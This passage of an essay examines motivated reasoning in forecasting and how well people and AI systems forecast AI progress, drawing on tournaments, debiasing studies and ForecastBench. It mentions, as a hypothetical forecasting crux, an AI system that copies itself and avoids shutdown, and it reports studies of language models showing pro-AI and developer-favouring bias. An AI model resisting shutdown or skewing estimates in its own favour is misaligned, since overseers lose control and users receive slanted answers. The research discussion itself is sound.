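The forecasters tended to react slightly too little to news. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each change had been smaller, accuracy fell by up to 4%. Nearly two-thirds of forecasters would have done better with larger changes, although the average gain would have been tiny. People who made small changes did so because their first forecasts were already good, so their results don't show that people should hold back when they revise.

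Forecasters also sometimes re-entered their previous forecast, and those who did this often were less accurate. They may have been unwilling to give up a belief, or may have thought their old forecast was good enough. The tournament didn't record what anyone hoped would happen, so the researchers could not tell which.

Frequent revision should help people forecast changes that start slowly, because a forecaster who looks again every month takes in evidence too gradual to attract attention otherwise. But revising often doesn't correct a wrong method, such as projecting compounding growth as a straight line.

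### Which remedies reach motive

Scoring forecasts gives people an accuracy goal, which should weaken a wish to reach a particular conclusion. It may also make errors harder to hide. According to Penn Today, people in power often word their predictions vaguely so that nobody can prove them wrong, but a tournament requires a number. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as a level playing field that reveals who makes more accurate probability estimates, and on which topics. A critic who gave a 5% chance to an event that then happened can still call it a fluke, but the score stays on record.

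The team's trials cannot show whether scoring reduces motivated disbelief, because the researchers scored everyone. They varied training and teamwork, but untrained people working alone had the same leader boards and reasons to be accurate as everyone else. To test the effect of scoring, researchers would have to leave some forecasters unscored and find another way to measure their accuracy.

Mellers hoped that tournaments would teach people to "put aside their wishful thoughts and preferences", as she says in *Scientists show prediction polls can outdo prediction markets* (2017). She, Tetlock and Hal Arkes looked for evidence of this in a two-year tournament on American domestic events, which arouse stronger political feelings than foreign ones. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), they argue that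 people who must turn their opinions into probabilities and track their accuracy will become more flexible, so that opposing sides move closer together.

Good Judgment reported that active participants were less polarised in their policy preferences than people who did not forecast. They described their own political attitudes as more moderate and thought their opponents were more moderate too. This fits the argument, but people who stay active in a forecasting tournament for two years may have been unusually moderate or patient to begin with. Moderate attitudes also do not guarantee unbiased forecasts, since someone could soften their views on taxes and still refuse to believe that a machine could do their job.

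*Predicting progress*, a paper on a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations, found that political ideology was of limited use in identifying accurate forecasters. This is less surprising if both sides make similar errors in opposite directions than if ideology is a major source of error on only one side.

The training mostly dealt with errors that people make even when they don't care about the outcome, such as ignoring a base rate or being overconfident. It also warned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. This is closer to motivated reasoning, since people who want a conclusion also look for evidence that supports it. But the researchers tested the training as a whole, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

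A technique called "consider the opposite" may do more to counter motivated reasoning. It asks people to look for reasons their conclusion might be wrong, or to imagine that the evidence had pointed the other way. It corrected the harsh judgments of unwelcome research that Kunda described. But it would also help someone who had no preferred conclusion and had only looked at one side, so its success in a given case doesn't prove that the error was motivated. Reviews of methods for reducing confirmation bias have found mixed effects at best.

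Early attempts to train people out of biases had little success, but *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) found that a single session could help. Participants played a computer game or watched a video about biases such as confirmation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. Both reduced the biases for at least two months, and the game, which gave people practice and personal feedback, worked better than the video. The researchers measured the biases with test problems, though, not with forecasts of real events, and a person can learn to spot a bias in an exercise but still miss it elsewhere.

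*Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025), a study of people who design software systems, sorts debiasing methods using a classification by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which also includes personal feedback. Telling people that biases exist or explaining how the biases might affect them takes the fewest resources. Giving each person individual feedback takes more, and long training takes the most. The study also criticises an earlier experiment in its field that appeared to reduce bias in students. That experiment tested the same students before and after a workshop, so practice from the first test could explain their improvement. Good Judgment's researchers avoided this problem by using an untrained group.

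Atanasov and colleagues say that the tournament is poorly suited to studying politically motivated reasoning. Most of its forecasters were American and its questions covered many countries, so few of them would have felt strongly about, for example, who would next lead Zimbabwe. Training may therefore work less well on questions where forecasters have a stake in the answer.

### Short questions, volunteers and broken trends

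Half of the questions closed within 81 days. Forecasters could therefore see their mistakes within months, whereas someone forecasting AI's effects in 2040 will wait years for a score and has little feedback to help correct their method.

The volunteers were also unusual. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that they were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and they gave up many hours for a small reward. After the first year, the team found no sign that training helped the most able volunteers more or less than the others. This is weak evidence that training would also help less able people, but nearly everyone in the comparison was a graduate. People who join a forecasting tournament already want to be accurate, so those most motivated to reach a particular conclusion may never sign up.

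The most serious concern about applying this training to AI is that it relies on the past. One question, opened in September 2011, asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for such events over four months, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19% would have earned about the same scores.

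One surprise doesn't make it wrong to start from a base rate, but doing so causes systematic error when the rate itself is changing. Atanasov and colleagues thought their findings would hold in a less stable world, because their questions covered upheavals such as the Arab Spring and the Greek financial crisis, and because the pattern was the same on questions where the status quo had ended. But their findings are about how people revise forecasts and don't show whether base rates remain a good starting point.

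Forecasts about AI depend heavily on which comparison class the forecaster picks. In 2022, a person asking whether AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have counted the years in which a machine had done so, found none, and given a very low probability. Another person could have counted how many earlier tests of AI had fallen within a few years of researchers calling them difficult, and given a much higher one. Both would have followed the training. Superforecasters gave that medal a low probability, which is consistent with the first approach. A forecaster who dreads the result also has a reason to prefer the first class, and can defend the choice with a respectable method.

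## Attempts to correct forecasts about AI

One way to challenge a forecaster's comparison class is to make them defend it to someone who chose another. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts of AI progress were too low, tried this with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who went through four stages of discussion over four months, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so a persuasive argument for a wrong answer should have earned nothing.

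*The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post on the results, explains that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to the same good predictions, but the groups did not converge. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts ended with a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while superforecasters gave it 1%.

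Moving towards the experts' views would have improved the superforecasters' forecasts on the AI benchmarks but made them worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. All the forecasters went through the same stages and saw four months of news along with the arguments, so even if they had changed their minds, it would have been hard to tell why.

### Eight weeks of argument

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive version, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 people, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by members of the effective altruism community. The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls.

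The table shows each group's median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). "Existential catastrophe" here means roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

| Question | Sceptical group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
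| Chance of AI that outdoes humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding what happens | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance that AI does humanity severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The worried group lowered its forecast by five points, but many participants said that the project's arguments had not caused their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

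The sceptics accepted that very capable AI would arrive but doubted that it would soon take control or kill everyone, partly because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption could come from normalcy bias or from a sensible reading of history. The worried group pointed to a different precedent, in which more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to settle this disagreement. The institute found that questions about progress in many abilities, and about AI's near-term economic effects, were not among those most likely to change people's minds.

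The participants' main task was to find questions that would do so, which the researchers call cruxes. Suppose Olga gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and Paul gives it 0.1%. They agree to watch whether, by 2030, independent testers find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Olga thinks there is a 50% chance that they will. She would move to 24% if they do and 16% if they don't. Paul thinks there is a 10% chance, and would move to 0.5% or to about 0.056%. Each person's present forecast has to equal the weighted average of their two possible future ones:

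Olga: 0.5 × 24% + 0.5 × 16% = 20%

Paul: 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.056% = 0.1%

If the testers find such a system, Paul's estimate will rise fivefold, but Olga's will rise too, and the gap between them will widen from 19.9 points to 23.5. If they don't, the gap will shrink to about 16 points, almost entirely because Olga's estimate will fall. The evidence that moves a sceptic most may therefore not bring the two sides closer.

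One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities. The researchers expected one of their top cruxes to close only 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap by 2030, or about 5%.

Another informative crux for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This could reflect social pressure, as with Kahan's refinery worker, or good sense, since a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence. The institute, citing Kunda, suggested motivated reasoning as a possible reason why so much discussion changed so little, but did not test this explanation.

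A commenter on the institute's post thought that motives would affect the worried group more. The commenter argued that members of this group would be among the most important people in history if they were right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising a forecast from 0.1% to 2%. That is plausible, but superforecasters also have reputations to protect, and the argument doesn't show that either group's forecast is wrong.

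The project had 22 hand-picked participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how argument affects forecasters in general. Most of its cruxes won't be resolved until 2030, so nobody yet knows which side should have changed its forecasts.

### Agreeing in advance on what would matter

In 2025 METR and the institute used a similar idea in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked participants whether AI would speed up AI research, and then how their answers would change if AI reached certain milestones.

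They defined the speed of progress as the growth rate of "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much power to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants gave the probability that progress would become three times as fast before 2029, with effective compute growing as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

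The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants then assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about whether AI would become that good, which people can observe.

A superforecaster who gave both median figures, 8% overall and 18% if AI passes the milestone, could not consistently think the milestone more than about 44% likely, since 0.44 × 18% is already about 8%. The two medians may come from different people, though.

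Some milestones, such as AI beating people at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench, would have given participants little new information because many already expected them by 2027. Assuming faster progress also did not resolve the disagreement about AI's effects on society. Experts gave at least an 18% chance to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold acceleration, so the gap in percentage points remained.

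Some of this may come from differences in interpretation. In their written reasons, the experts generally treated a threefold acceleration as implying AGI, while superforecasters were split on whether it did. METR called the results only suggestive because there were few participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

The value of a conditional question depends on the milestone it uses. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to find early events that would be informative about the danger from AI. The resulting questions were more informative than existing ones (p = 0.025), as measured by how much people said the answers would change their minds. This doesn't show that those people would then forecast more accurately.

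These methods could still make motivated disbelief harder to sustain. Someone who has written "a month-long project would take me from 8% to 18%" will find it awkward to dismiss such projects as evidence afterwards. But people may not make the revisions they predict, and the METR pilot recorded only their predictions.

### Better numbers to start from

An easier remedy is to show forecasters the latest score, the trend behind it and a chart on a logarithmic scale. Indirect evidence suggests this would help. Simple trend extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, AI Digest's respondents forecast higher FrontierMath scores after OpenAI's announcement, and people extended epidemic curves more accurately on a logarithmic scale.

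None of these cases involved randomly choosing which forecasters of AI saw the better numbers. The AI Digest comparison comes closest, but the people who answered after the announcement may have differed from those who answered before it.

A randomised trial could give half the participants a benchmark's latest score and the other half a score from a year earlier, and separately vary the scale of the chart. Researchers could score the forecasts within a year. If they also asked participants how they would feel about rapid progress, they could test whether the latest score improved forecasts as much among people who dread such progress as among people who want it. If the improvement were much smaller among those who dread it, motivated disbelief would be a more likely contributor to forecasting errors.

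Better numbers also leave a forecaster with a choice of trends, as Todd's halfway forecasts showed.

### Help from an AI system

In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 991 people answered a few forecasting questions about the world in general, with an AI assistant to consult. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that followed the methods of good forecasters, and others had one designed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both stronger assistants made people 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

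The deliberately poor assistant helped about as much as the good one, so the benefit may have come from discussing the question with any capable partner, or from having any number to compare with one's own. The small number of questions makes it hard to tell. The researchers also weren't studying motive. An assistant's number doesn't depend on what its user hopes for, but the user still decides whether to accept it. Thaler's participants trusted a source more when its message suited them.

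Since then, AI systems have become much better forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests models only on questions about the future, so the answers cannot have been in their training data. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest from regularly updated data, such as share prices or counts of protests. In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best model, and leading models did only about as well as the median member of the public. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead, but by a modest margin.

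Superforecasters on the LEAP panel had expected AI to pass them on ForecastBench by 2028, sooner than the median expert (2030) or member of the public (2033), according to figures Good Judgment quotes. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on market questions, which no system had done before.

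The institute warned that its results fitted parity better than an AI lead. For Cassi's system, a test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data were quite compatible with no difference, though this doesn't prove there was none. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which had prompted the announcement, used Metaculus results to estimate that the best systems would score about 31 there, compared with 36 for top professionals.

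Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The human scores came from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise often. The institute used statistical adjustments to compare those forecasts with AI forecasts on later questions, and it acknowledged that the adjustments become less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

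Good Judgment also asked whether the systems were forecasting or copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. In a Financial Times test, an AI system matched the market on American interest-rate decisions, and its output described heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they gave a cut a 100% chance, while the system gave it less than 90%. This is a small advantage on one question, because a 90% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.01 when the event happens.

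Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, took up the copying question with 423,396 resolved forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. It reports accuracy on an index derived from the Brier score:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

The benchmark gives a score of 50 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts, and adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions. Dominus calculated that submitting the displayed market price would score 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6.

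Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Their results are less likely to be luck because other people had singled them out beforehand, but the superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have done better to copy the price exactly. These results don't show how the leading systems work, since their developers don't publish what information they use.

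A system that stays close to the crowd's forecast will repeat the crowd's errors. If people on a prediction market underestimate AI because they dislike it, the system will produce a similarly low forecast that looks like an independent opinion. This problem would not show up in the results on interest rates or share prices.

### Language models that favour AI

An AI system could also introduce an error of its own. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported that language models express more positive attitudes to AGI than people do. It is based on *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025), which gave 39 survey questions to seven models and three groups of people. On a scale where 5 is most positive, the models averaged 3.77 and the people 2.97.

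This is weak evidence about forecasts. The questions covered feelings such as excitement, trust and comfort, and someone can be excited about AGI without expecting it soon. The researchers tested the models around New Year 2024, so they are now old. The 337 people were mostly from Serbia and many were young, so the comparison doesn't show what people in general think.

The companies' commercial interests do not seem to explain the scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score, 4.12, but Mistral's small open model scored 4.11, and Google's Bard had the lowest score, 3.32. The three models from OpenAI and Google averaged 3.74, slightly below the 3.86 of the three open models from Mistral and Meta. Bojić and colleagues suggest that the training text may have contained more favourable than unfavourable writing about technology, or that later training may have encouraged a positive tone. In *Toward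 a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026), an account of the research, Bojić says that the research did not demonstrate deliberate manipulation.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) provides better evidence of error because it compares models' estimates with known values. Models overestimated salaries more for AI jobs than for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI one, the predicted salary rose by about 10%. The models also overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials from AI programmes by about 28% more than those from comparable computing programmes.

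*Value Leakage* (2026) asked models for the probability that large language models would lead to AGI by 2035, and varied the company named in the question. Some models gave a higher probability when the question named their own developer. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the same answer either way, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 3.9% lower when the company was Google. The company's name should hardly affect the answer, so these shifts are a sign of bias even though the outcome is not yet known.

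A pro-AI bias in an assistant might cancel a person's underestimate, but nobody could rely on it to be the right size. A model may also underestimate AI progress if its training data ends before the latest results and it doesn't look them up. Trabelsi and colleagues' method suggests a check that researchers could run before using a model to correct forecasts of AI. They could ask the model to estimate recent AI results and comparable results in other fields, all published after its training data ends, and compare the errors.
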